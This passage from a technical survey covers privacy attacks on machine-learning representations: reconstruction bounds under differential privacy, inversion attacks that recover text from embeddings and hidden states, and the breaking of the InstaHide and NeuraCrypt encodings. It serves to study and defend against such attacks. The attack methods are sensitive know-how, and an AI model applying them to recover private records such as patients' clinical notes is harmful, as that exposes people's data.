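Pixel error is a crude measure of harm, since it can be large when a face is shifted sideways by a few pixels, even though the face is still recognizable. The method therefore lets the developer measure error in any fixed set of features. Bourne and Allison use LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity that compares the features an image-recognition network computes from two pictures. They give no perceptual bound for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because the LPIPS network was trained on ImageNet.

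Each cell below gives the model's accuracy, then the minimum error in pixels, then the minimum error in perceptual features. The CelebA task was to predict whether the person is male.

| ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% / 91% / 91% | 19% / 89% / 95% | 92% / 89% / 94% | 12% / 87% |
| 4 | 95% / 85% / 83% | 56% / 82% / 90% | 95% / 81% / 89% | 44% / 80% |
| 8 | 97% / 75% / 73% | 66% / 71% / 82% | 96% / 70% / 80% | 60% / 68% |
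| 16 | 97% / 56% / 54% | 70% / 52% / 61% | 96% / 51% / 59% | 66% / 45% |
| 32 | 97% / 13% / 17% | 74% / 13% / 19% | 97% / 13% / 17% | 70% / 0% |
| No privacy | 99% | 91% | 97% | 78% |

For CelebA, ε = 16 looks like a good tradeoff. The classifier is one percentage point less accurate than without differential privacy, and every attacker's average error is at least half that of a blind guess. CIFAR-10 has no comparable setting, because even at ε = 32 the model is 17 points less accurate than without differential privacy. Bourne and Allison didn't tune the training for each value of ε, so a developer could probably get higher accuracy.

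By ε = 64, the bounds have fallen to zero on all four datasets. A bound of zero doesn't mean that an attack works, but the leakage on CelebA has by then reached 33 bits, enough to single out one person among 8 billion. An attacker with a catalogue of faces could in principle use those bits to find the right face.

#### The gap between the bounds and the best attack

To see how far real attackers are from these limits, Bourne and Allison adapted the shortlist attack of Hayes and colleagues. They chose the network most favourable to the attacker, a single layer whose gradient is the input image itself. They replaced the shortlist, which had contained the target, with 58,000 other digits or 44,000 other faces. The attack calculates how well each of these images would explain the noisy gradients and outputs an average of the images, weighted by how well each one fits.

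The attack's error stayed well above the bounds. With 8 bits of leakage on MNIST, the bound was 40% and the attack's pixel error was 85%. When each step used a random 2% of the data, the error rose to 92%, because the attacker no longer knew which steps had involved the target. On CelebA the error did not fall below about 71%, even with 72 bits, because an average of other people's faces is only a rough match for a new one. This is a weakness of the attack, and an attack with a better model of faces might reach a lower error.

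Part of the gap arises because the proof treats every block of coordinates as if all the leaked information were about that block, although the same 8 bits can't fully describe every block at once. To measure this effect, Bourne and Allison built an artificial release that uses its bits as effectively as possible. It sorts all digits into 256 groups of similar ones and publishes the number of the target's group, which takes 8 bits. An attacker who answers with the group's average digit has an error of 69%. When they counted, for each block, only the information this release revealed about it, the bound rose from 40% to 66%, so nearly all the slack in the proof comes from how it treats the blocks. The remaining gap, from 69% to 85%, has to do with DP-SGD, which leaks a faint, noisy version of the whole gradient, whereas the artificial release reveals the most useful information first. Some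 of it may also be due to a suboptimal attack or an overestimate of the leakage.

The bound applies to the average error over all records, so some people can be less protected than it suggests. At leakages below one bit, between 9% and 40% of targets had errors below the bound, depending on the collection and the measure. The bound also assumes that records are independent. If the developer tries many settings on the private data and an attacker can observe those runs too, each run adds to the leakage. The published figures do not account for this tuning.

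The simple facts in a record are again the larger problem for the hospital. The developer could apply the method to a feature that encodes only a yes/no diagnosis, but the 1.8 bits leaked at ε = 8 are more than such a diagnosis contains, so the calculation would offer little or no protection.

### What private training costs an encoder

These classifiers each do one task, but an encoder has to produce vectors that are useful for tasks its developer hasn't thought of. Developers have needed enormous datasets to train one privately. In 2023 Yaodong Yu and colleagues trained an image encoder, ViP, on web images from LAION-400M, with ε = 8 and one image as the unit of privacy. A linear classifier trained on its vectors reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues trained DP-Cap to caption images,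 using 233 million image-caption pairs, again with ε = 8 but with one pair as the unit of privacy. A linear classifier trained on its vectors reached 65.8%.

Scale helps because the noise stays the same size while more examples contribute to each gradient. A single hospital with 10,000 notes can't reach that scale alone. It could start from a privately trained public model and fine-tune it with DP-SGD, which would provide a guarantee for both the public training data and the hospital's. The two guarantees might cover different units, though.

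The largest published text model trained with differential privacy is VaultGemma, which guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers at Google found it roughly as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. They also prompted it with the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, checked whether its continuations matched the next 50, and detected no memorisation. A model can leak information without repeating text, and someone who holds the weights can try attacks other than prompting. VaultGemma's formal guarantee limits those attacks too, at least for any single sequence. A model with ε in the thousands could pass the same memorisation test but would have no such limit on other attacks.

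### Are large budgets worth having?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret privacy budgets above ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues place them in the weakest of their tiers. A developer who accepts ε = 8 already relies partly on experiments, and one who accepts ε = 1,000 relies on them almost entirely.

The best argument for using DP-SGD with a large budget is that it has outperformed the alternatives. Many developers use heuristic defences, such as adjusting the training so that the model memorises less, which reduce accuracy only slightly but come with no guarantee. In 2024 Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five of them. Earlier tests had measured the average success of membership inference, often with weak attacks. Aerni and colleagues used stronger attacks, looked at the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times the leakage those tests had suggested.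 None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy. The budgets of those DP-SGD models were well above 1,000, according to Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, which is too large for the guarantee to mean anything, so clipping and a little noise evidently protect people in practice even without a useful guarantee.

Edwige Cyffers argued in a 2025 position paper that developers shouldn't drop DP in favour of uncertified methods just because an acceptable ε would have to be large or is hard to interpret. On this view, privacy risk is hard to judge with any method, and leaving out ε only hides the difficulty. Ziller and colleagues go further, calling it negligent to train on sensitive data without any DP. Both positions are convincing when the choice is between a large privacy budget and no DP. A large budget also gives developers a starting point, since every reduction in ε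 brings the model closer to a real guarantee.

The argument against such large budgets is that a publisher may treat one as permission to release a model that would otherwise have stayed inside the hospital. The evidence for safety at ε = 10⁹ is that certain attacks failed, which is weak evidence because better attacks may succeed. The 2022 attack failed at budgets where a better one succeeded a year later against the same kinds of model. The attack on medical images had no knowledge of what scans look like, and a diffusion model would have supplied some. Attackers can also keep a published model and wait for better methods, and the hospital can't add noise to copies already downloaded.

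A failed reconstruction also does not show that easier attacks would fail. Ziller and colleagues accept that smaller privacy budgets remain necessary where membership in the training data is sensitive, as it would be for patients of an HIV clinic. Under their criterion of 80% structural similarity, an attack would count as a failure even if it produced a blurred scan in which a doctor could still see the tumour. A budget that protected images may not protect clinical notes, because a sentence contains far less detail than an image and an attacker could guess much of the sentence from the rest.

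Future attacks matter less if the privacy budget is far below the effective dimension of the data, where the theorems rule out accurate reconstruction. The hospital could defend a budget of several dozen on those grounds if it were concerned only about the full content of a record, had measured how its records vary, and used software that added the intended noise. To protect individual diagnoses, it would need a budget of about 1 or less for each patient, which would reduce accuracy on a small dataset.

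## Experiments that recover inputs from unprotected embeddings and activations

If the hospital sends out one vector per note without adding noise, it has no guarantee limiting what a recipient can learn, even if it trained the encoder with DP-SGD. Researchers have estimated the risk by embedding texts they already have, trying to recover the texts from the vectors, and comparing the results with the originals.

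### Why the vectors contain names and dates

Developers usually train a text encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and the one that follows it. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, describe the usual objective, which is to give paired sentences similar vectors and unrelated sentences dissimilar ones. Suppose one sentence says that Mrs Okafor started insulin on 3 March, and the unrelated sentences include some about other diabetic patients. The topic alone doesn't show which sentence it is paired with, but the name and date do. Training therefore favours weights that keep such details in the vector. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, likewise note that training makes good embeddings preserve wording as well as meaning.

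A vector also has more than enough bits to store the exact wording of a short passage. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, specifying one token takes about 15 bits, so a passage of 32 tokens takes at most 480 bits. A vector of 768 numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, has 24,576 bits.

In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found that some embedding coordinates are much more sensitive than others to a particular private concept, such as a medical condition.

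### From loose words to whole passages

Song and Raghunathan warned in 2020 that an embedding is not safe just because it is "simply a vector of real numbers". Their attacks recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. They also trained a classifier on embeddings, using 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. It picked the right author out of hundreds 1.5 to 3 times as accurately as earlier methods of analysing writing style, although the encoder had not been trained to distinguish authors.

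Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used a method called Vec2Text to recover whole passages with their words in order. The attacker must be able to run the encoder on texts of their choice, but doesn't need its weights. The attacker embeds about five million public passages and uses them to train a language model to write a passage from its embedding. This model's guess typically contains about two thirds of the right tokens but is almost never exactly right.

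The attacker then embeds the guess. A second model takes this embedding, the target vector, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a corrected guess. The attacker repeats this cycle up to 50 times. In one example, the target was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and birthplace. The second had the right year, the third was correct except for a missing comma, and the fourth matched the target exactly.

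Vec2Text recovers far more passages when it re-embeds each guess. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 52% of Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 4% for a version that edited its guesses without re-embedding them. Keeping several candidates in each round, instead of only the best one, raised exact recovery to 92%.

The table gives the best results for each kind of text. GTR is a public encoder whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, and ada-002 is a commercial one from OpenAI. Token F1 measures how many tokens the guess and the original have in common, regardless of order, and is 100 when they all match.

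| Encoder and text | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia | 32 | 92% | 99 |
| ada-002, web pages | 32 | 61% | 96 |
| ada-002, web pages | 81 | 8% | 84 |
| GTR, clinical notes | 32 | 26% | 81 |

An attacker can tell which reconstructions are exact without having the original text. Different texts almost never have the same embedding, so if a guess has exactly the same embedding as the target, the attacker can be confident that it is the original text.

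### Reproducing Vec2Text

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack with the models that Morris and colleagues had released. They exactly recovered 94% of the Wikipedia passages, compared with 92% in the original experiment, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, compared with 8.0%.

However, Seputis and colleagues recovered only 4.8% of 32-token web passages, while Morris and colleagues had recovered 61% using a model trained for that length. That model hadn't been released, so Seputis and colleagues had to use one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. Both released models worked best on texts about as long as their training texts. This gives the hospital little protection, because an attacker can train models for different lengths.

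Seputis and colleagues tested unfamiliar kinds of text. Their token F1 scores were close to the original for claims about climate change, but lower for biomedical texts (43, compared with 60) and news (36, compared with 52). They suspect that the original experiments used other versions of the model, and they found that some of those experiments used as few as 90 texts.

They also tried passwords from a 2015 leak, which have little meaning for an encoder to preserve. The attack on ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR recovered none, and they couldn't determine why. An attacker wouldn't need an inversion model to recover a password on a public list, because the attacker could embed the whole list and look for a match.

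In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained new Vec2Text models for GTR and two commercial encoders. Training took about 61 hours on five GPUs for each commercial encoder. They tested 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts that each attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

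| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same general prompts, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related prompts were questions people might ask a chatbot, not clinical notes. Many may have followed common patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once, so small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

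The rates in the table probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate per round. They recovered 9% on GTR embeddings of Wikipedia text, while Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% with a longer search and a model trained for the right length.

### Attackers with fewer resources

Vec2Text requires a new inversion model for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed this requirement with a method called ZSInvert, in which an ordinary language model writes candidate texts one token at a time. At each step, the model proposes 30 continuations for each of 30 partial texts, and the attacker embeds all 900 and keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the target. The attacker first asks the model to tell a story, then asks for sentences similar to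 the best result and searches again.

A separate model, trained once in ten minutes, can clean up the text that ZSInvert reconstructs. Its training examples came from attacks on a single encoder, but it also improved reconstructions from three others. On 32-token web passages, ZSInvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60, well below Vec2Text. Without the clean-up step, ZSInvert took 30 seconds per email on one GPU. At that speed, 10,000 short notes would take three and a half days.

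Both methods need to run the encoder, so a hospital might try keeping its encoder secret. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation. The attacker has a file of vectors from an unknown encoder, but can't run that encoder and doesn't have the text behind any of the vectors. The attacker also has another encoder and knows that the hidden texts are in English.

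Vec2vec relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar ways. Two notes about the same illness will be close together in both encoders' spaces, even though their coordinates differ. The attacker trains a network to translate vectors from the unknown space into the familiar one. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to make it misclassify them. The training also penalises translations that change the similarities between texts, or that don't return to the original vector when translated back.

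On text like the training data, the translated vector was usually closer to the correct text's vector than to any of the 8,191 others. With embeddings of medical records, results depended heavily on the pair of encoders. When the two encoders were built on different underlying models, the closest vector was the correct one between 1% and 60% of the time. The attacker could also pick the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were nearest to each translated record. At least one of the ten was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation.

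Jha and colleagues then fed translated vectors to an existing inversion method. With the best pair of encoders, the output revealed information from 80% of the emails in a sample of 50 from Enron, including names, dates and lunch orders.

The translation needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. In one test, the closest match was correct 92% of the time with a million vectors, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000, the number in the hospital's file. A file that small from a secret encoder would therefore have resisted this attack, unless the attacker could find more vectors from the same encoder elsewhere. But keeping the encoder secret also limits what the recipients can do. They could still group the notes or train a classifier, but they could not search the collection with a new question, because they would need access to the encoder to embed it.

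### Hidden states inside language models

A language model also computes a vector, called a hidden state or activation, for every token of the input at each layer. The hospital might send these vectors out too, for example by running the first few layers of a large model on its own computers and sending the hidden states to a cloud company that runs the rest. The company would not receive the text, but it would receive thousands of numbers for every token instead of one vector for the whole note.

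In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token, except for a set of weights with probability zero. The theorem covers models that, like most chatbots, read text from left to right. Engineers had some reason to think that deep layers were safe, because each layer transforms the input further and many individual operations discard information, but the theorem shows that the model as a whole almost certainly doesn't.

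The proof treats the distance between the hidden states of two given prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. A model with random initial weights therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

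They also searched about five billion pairs of prompts in six models for collisions, then 343 billion pairs chosen to be especially similar in each of two models, and found none.

A one-to-one map can still be hard to reverse. Encryption, for example, has to be one-to-one for anyone to decrypt the message. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where there is a single correct answer but the attacker has to compute it efficiently. The theorem also doesn't specify how far apart the hidden states are, so rounding or noise could in principle make two prompts indistinguishable.

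Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from its hidden states, given the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one produces the observed state. Once the first token is known, the second state depends only on the second token, and the attacker continues this way to the end of the prompt. The number of attempts is at most the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary, and gradients help the attacker try likely tokens first. On GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that data protection law should treat stored hidden states like the text itself. They leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone, which is closer to the problem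 of inverting an embedding.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked larger models by adjusting all the input tokens at once until the hidden states matched. On short prompts to a 32-layer Llama 2 model, exact recovery fell from 53% at layer 2 to 32% at layer 16 and 4% at the last layer. This decline is probably due to a limit of the attack rather than a loss of information, since SIPIT's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

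Length is much less of an obstacle with hidden states than with embeddings, because a longer text produces more hidden-state vectors. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with a token F1 of 87. An attacker without the model's weights can train an inversion model on hidden states from similar texts, an approach that reached a token F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

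### Long notes, unfamiliar notes and partial recovery

An embedding has the same size however long the text is. Vec2Text exactly recovered 66% of short questions averaging 16 tokens, but its token F1 was only between 50 and 65 for most collections of texts close to 128 tokens long. Morris and colleagues did not test longer texts, and a discharge summary can run to thousands of tokens. If the hospital computes one vector for a whole summary, these attacks probably can't recover its full text. But search systems often split documents into short passages and embed each one separately, in which case every passage may be short enough to recover.

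Unfamiliar wording also makes recovery harder. At the same length of 32 tokens, Vec2Text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages but only 26% of clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations. The attack model had been trained only on Wikipedia, so an attacker who trained on clinical notes would probably do better. Adding Gaussian noise to the vectors defeats the original Vec2Text, but Wang and colleagues have built an attack that recovers some of the text despite the noise.

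The 26% also understates the harm to patients. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of US hospital records, in which researchers had replaced the removed names with fake ones. Vec2Text recovered the patient's or staff member's full name in 89% of cases, including many notes it got partly wrong. One reconstruction changed the surname Arntson to Arpson, an error anyone with a list of names from that ward could fix, but still correctly described an infant on a ventilator.

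ZSInvert's reconstructions of Enron emails were even less accurate. With one encoder the token F1 was only 22, yet a language model used as a judge classified 92% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original. This was a low standard, since any information counted. But one garbled reconstruction still revealed that the recipient had been promoted to managing director, and a garbled reconstruction of a clinical note could similarly reveal a diagnosis.

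An attacker can't trust every detail of an imperfect reconstruction. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a similarity of 0.99 to the target vector, where 1 is a perfect match, but gave the wrong day of birth and the wrong town. A reconstructed note could attribute the wrong illness to a patient, which can also do harm. To check a fact, an attacker who can run the encoder can write two versions of the note, one with the diagnosis and one without, and see which version's vector is closer to the hospital's.

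## Experiments on representations released with noise or secret encodings

The hospital could alter the vectors before releasing them. Some developers have tried transforming each record with a secret key, and others have tried adding much less noise than differential privacy requires. Both methods keep the data almost as useful, and both stopped the attacks their designers tried. Other researchers then built adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, and these did far better.

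### Blending images with a one-time key

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed InstaHide, a way for several hospitals to train an image classifier together without showing each other their images. In its strongest form, InstaHide blends each private image with another private image and four random public ones, and blends the labels of the two private images in the same proportions. It then flips the sign of each pixel value with probability 1/2 (the values are centred on zero). Each image gets a new blend and a new pattern of signs on every pass through the training data.

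On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on these encodings were about 90% accurate, compared with 95% for ordinary training and 72% for DP-SGD. The designers calculated that a brute-force search for the four public images in one encoding would take about 10²⁸ attempts. Several more sophisticated attacks they tried also failed. They published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

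Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100 private images in under an hour. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the sign flips irrelevant. They then trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings contain the same private image. Its 91% accuracy was enough to sort the encodings into 100 groups. The encodings in a group share one private image while the rest of the blend varies, so averaging them brings out the shared image, much as averaging repeated noisy releases cancels the noise. The attackers could also work out the proportions of the blend from the blended labels. This let them set up and solve equations for the private images, which gave much sharper results than averaging.

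Huang and colleagues replied that the running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, that the attack needs many encodings, and that in federated learning an attacker would see only gradients computed from the encodings. Going from 100 images to 10,000 would make the slowest step a million times slower, though someone might find a faster algorithm. The other two replies are weaker. Carlini and colleagues also built an attack that works on a single encoding if the attacker has the collection of public images. A network restores the signs, and the attacker then finds the public images in the blend and subtracts them. The designers had argued that their scheme was secure in federated learning because the gradients reveal no more than the encodings do. That argument fails once the encodings are broken, even though the attack doesn't work on gradients. The reply about gradients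 also doesn't apply to a hospital that wants to release the encoded file itself.

### Running x-rays through a secret network

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes an encoding for hospitals that want to publish x-rays. The hospital generates a neural network with random weights, keeps the weights secret, and publishes the network's outputs with the diagnoses. The network cuts each x-ray into 256 patches, turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and shuffles the patches.

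Classifiers trained on one hospital's encoded x-rays scored 80 on average, the same as classifiers trained on the raw images. The score is the percentage of the time a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. When two hospitals pooled their data, each encoding its x-rays with its own secret network, the score rose to 82.

According to the theorem behind the design, the published file would reveal only the diagnoses if the hospital chose its encoding at random from all the one-to-one functions that replace each possible image with one that has the same diagnosis. But choosing such a function requires a list of all possible images and their diagnoses, so Yala and colleagues used a random network as an approximation. They stated that the theorem does not cover the network and that their own failed attacks did not prove it private. They too published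 a challenge.

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved the NeuraCrypt challenge in *NeuraCrypt is not private*. The task was to match 14,643 x-rays to their encodings, which were given in random order. The attack matched all of them correctly in under six hours on one machine, whereas random guessing gets one match right on average.

The attack began with a model that judges whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The attackers trained it using their own random networks, since anyone can generate networks of the same design. It was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the patches of a whole image raised the accuracy above 95%. That is still too low to find one x-ray among thousands, because a test that wrongly accepts 5% of mismatched pairs accepts about 730 wrong x-rays for each encoding.

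The attackers therefore used a flaw in NeuraCrypt's design, which marks each patch's position by adding the same set of numbers in every image. These marks allowed them to undo the shuffling, which improved the matches, and the better matches then improved the unshuffling. They could also train a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs. About 60 correct pairs contain enough numbers to determine its roughly 30 million weights.

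This attack identifies x-rays the attacker already has, but does not reconstruct ones the attacker hasn't seen. It is still harmful because an insurer with a copy of someone's x-ray could look up the published diagnosis. The copied network may be more harmful, because Yala and colleagues had assumed that anyone who learned the secret network could easily turn the encodings back into images.

### Why useful encodings leak

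The 2020 paper on InstaHide also contains theorems about encodings in general. The theorems use a strict test of privacy. The attacker names two records with the same label, the publisher encodes one of them, and the attacker guesses which one. If the encoding hides everything except the label, the attacker is right half the time.

If recipients can use the encodings to train classifiers for many unrelated attributes, such as sex, smoking, diabetes and kidney disease, an attacker can encode other records, train the same classifiers and apply them to the target's encoding. Each prediction may be unreliable, but two random patients differ in many of the attributes, so the attacker can combine the predictions to tell which patient it is. Carlini and colleagues proved that with enough unrelated attributes and few enough classifier errors, the attacker almost always identifies the right patient.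 The hospital's embeddings are a clear example, because researchers want them for tasks that nobody has planned yet.

The proof requires that the attacker can run the encoding, so it doesn't cover encodings with a secret key, such as NeuraCrypt. It also requires the encoding to be useful for many tasks. A hospital that publishes only each patient's diabetes status passes the test, and its release is still fully useful for studying diabetes. A more general theorem covers encodings that process a whole dataset together, but for n records it gives the attacker an advantage of only about 1/(3n) over guessing. With 10,000 records this is one part in 30,000, which differential privacy would also allow. Failing the strict test also doesn't mean that an attacker can rebuild the record. InstaHide did not resist reconstruction, but the theorems leave open the possibility that another useful encoding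 could.

### A little Gaussian noise

Adding noise needs no secret key. Morris and colleagues tested this defence when they published Vec2Text, by adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the embedding. Noise at σ = 0.01 severely weakened Vec2Text and hardly affected search results. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five collections, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each, and also found that σ = 0.01 worked best among the noise levels they tried.

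They also tried a simpler defence, rounding each coordinate to 8 bits. On a collection of debate arguments, this left search quality unchanged and cut the attack's BLEU score from 59 to 19. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original, and a perfect copy scores 100. But a rounded vector still has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, over ten times as many as a 32-token passage needs. The attack used a model trained on unrounded vectors, and one trained on rounded vectors would probably recover much more.

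### Removing the noise before inverting

Wang and colleagues tested what an attacker who expects the noise can do. They first explained why Vec2Text fails. Vec2Text improves a guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target's. In their setting, both embeddings are noisy because the attacker can embed text only through a service that adds fresh noise every time. The noise in the target embedding has a length of about 0.28 (σ√768), and the noise in the difference between the two embeddings has a length of about 0.39. As the guess gets better, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so Vec2Text ends up correcting the text to fit the noise.

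Their attack, DAEI, puts a denoiser in front of Vec2Text. This is a small network that takes a noisy vector and estimates the clean one. Developers normally train a denoiser by showing it the clean answers, but this attacker has none. Wang and colleagues got around the problem with a formula from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If y is a noisy vector with d coordinates and h(y) is the denoiser's output, then

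‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ²·div h(y) − dσ²

equals, on average, the squared distance from h(y) to the clean vector. The first term is large if the denoiser moves the vector a long way. In the second, div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input, so it penalises a denoiser that lets the noise through. A denoiser that changes nothing scores 0 + 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is exactly the average squared length of the noise. The attacker can train the denoiser to lower this score using noisy vectors alone.

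The attacker then trains an inversion model on denoised vectors and tunes the two models together. In the correction rounds, the denoiser cleans both the target embedding and the embedding of each guess. Wang and colleagues trained on up to seven million texts and tested reconstructions of up to 32 tokens from the embeddings of two encoders, GTR and GTE, with σ = 0.01.

| Attack | GTR, BLEU | GTR, token F1 | GTE, BLEU | GTE, token F1 |
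|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 87 | 43.9 | 76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 50 | 8.5 | 32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Denoiser and inversion model trained separately | 36.2 | 72 | 26.9 | 59 |
| DAEI | 48.8 | 77 | 31.5 | 63 |

The paper's headline figure is a 154% relative improvement in BLEU on GTR, from 19.2 to 48.8. The comparison with clean vectors is more useful to a hospital. Noise lowered the original Vec2Text's BLEU score by nearly four fifths, but lowered DAEI's by only about a fifth. Wang and colleagues did not report how many texts they recovered exactly, and a BLEU of 49 means the recovered texts still contain many errors.

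DAEI also worked on unfamiliar kinds of text. On medical exam questions it scored 48.7, compared with 66.9 for Vec2Text on clean vectors. On news articles, which were about twice as long as the other texts, it scored 7.9, but the score without noise was only 10.2. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 without retraining the denoiser lowered DAEI's score on the main test from 48.8 to 39.7.

The denoiser itself removed surprisingly little noise. Before the joint tuning, it reduced the squared error by 29% on GTR and 24% on GTE.

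DAEI assumes that the attacker can submit texts to the noisy service and knows that the noise is Gaussian. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times. If the hospital used a public encoder, a recipient of its file could run the encoder without noise, train the denoiser on clean answers and compare the target with clean embeddings of the guesses. DAEI's scores therefore probably understate what such a recipient could recover.

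### How much information gets through the noise

A short calculation would have shown that σ = 0.01 cannot guarantee much. For vectors of length 1 the sensitivity is 2, so as a form of local differential privacy this noise has a budget of

ρ = 2² / (2 × 0.01²) = 20,000,

or ε of about 21,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general entropy bound would allow the release to reveal 20,000 nats about each note, which is no restriction. For Gaussian noise there is a tighter limit, Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. A vector of length 1 with d coordinates can carry at most

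(d/2)·log₂(1 + 1/(dσ²))

bits through the noise. For d = 768 and σ = 0.01 this is about 1,460 bits. A 32-token passage needs at most about 480 bits, and usually far fewer because real text is predictable. The noisy vector therefore has room for the whole passage three times over.

The amount of noise alone cannot rule out exact recovery of the passage, though recovery may still fail because the noise hides the difference between similar passages or the search takes too much computing. GTR's vectors also appear to be shorter than 1. The noisy vectors in the experiment had an average cosine similarity of 0.918 to the clean ones, which implies a length of about 0.64. That lowers the limit to about 1,020 bits, which is still twice what the passage needs.

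Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate hardly hinders an attacker who knows all of a note except the diagnosis. The attacker can embed the note with each of two possible diagnoses and see which vector is closer to the released one. If the two vectors are 0.1 apart, the attacker picks the wrong diagnosis only if the noise moves the released vector more than 0.05 towards the wrong one. That is five standard deviations, and it happens about three times in ten million.

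The table shows how these figures change with the amount of noise.

| σ | Length of the noise | ρ per vector | Most bits that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 20,000 | 1,460 |
| 0.03 | 0.83 | 2,200 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 200 | 68 |
| 1.41 | 39 | 1 | 0.4 |

At σ = 0.1, an attacker cannot recover 32 random tokens, but 68 bits are still more than enough to reveal individual diagnoses.

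### One vector or an average

The last row has a strict budget, ρ = 1, and the noise is 39 times as long as the vector, which leaves almost no utility for single notes. Two notes on quite different subjects might have vectors that are 1 apart. A researcher who had both clean vectors and a noisy copy of one could tell which note the copy came from only 64% of the time. Searching a collection of such noisy vectors would not work.

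For the average of all 10,000 vectors, the same budget requires noise with a length of 0.004. If the hospital instead adds noise to each vector and the researcher averages them, much of the noise cancels, but the rest has a length of 39/√10,000 = 0.39. This is a hundred times more noise than if the hospital had averaged first, for the same protection per note.

The hospital could instead publish separate averages for groups of notes, such as one per department and year. For a group of k notes, the noise at ρ = 1 has a length of 39/k, which is 0.39 for 100 notes and 0.04 for 1,000. If each note belongs to exactly one group, and its content doesn't affect which one, replacing a note changes only one average, so the budget for the whole set is still ρ = 1 per note. Researchers could compare departments or follow changes over time, but they could not look up similar cases.

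### Defences between these extremes

Several groups have looked for a way to release individual vectors with more protection than σ = 0.01 gives and more utility than ρ = 1 allows.

**Metric privacy** makes the guarantee depend on how similar two records are. For any two vectors x and x′ at distance d(x, x′), and any set O of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

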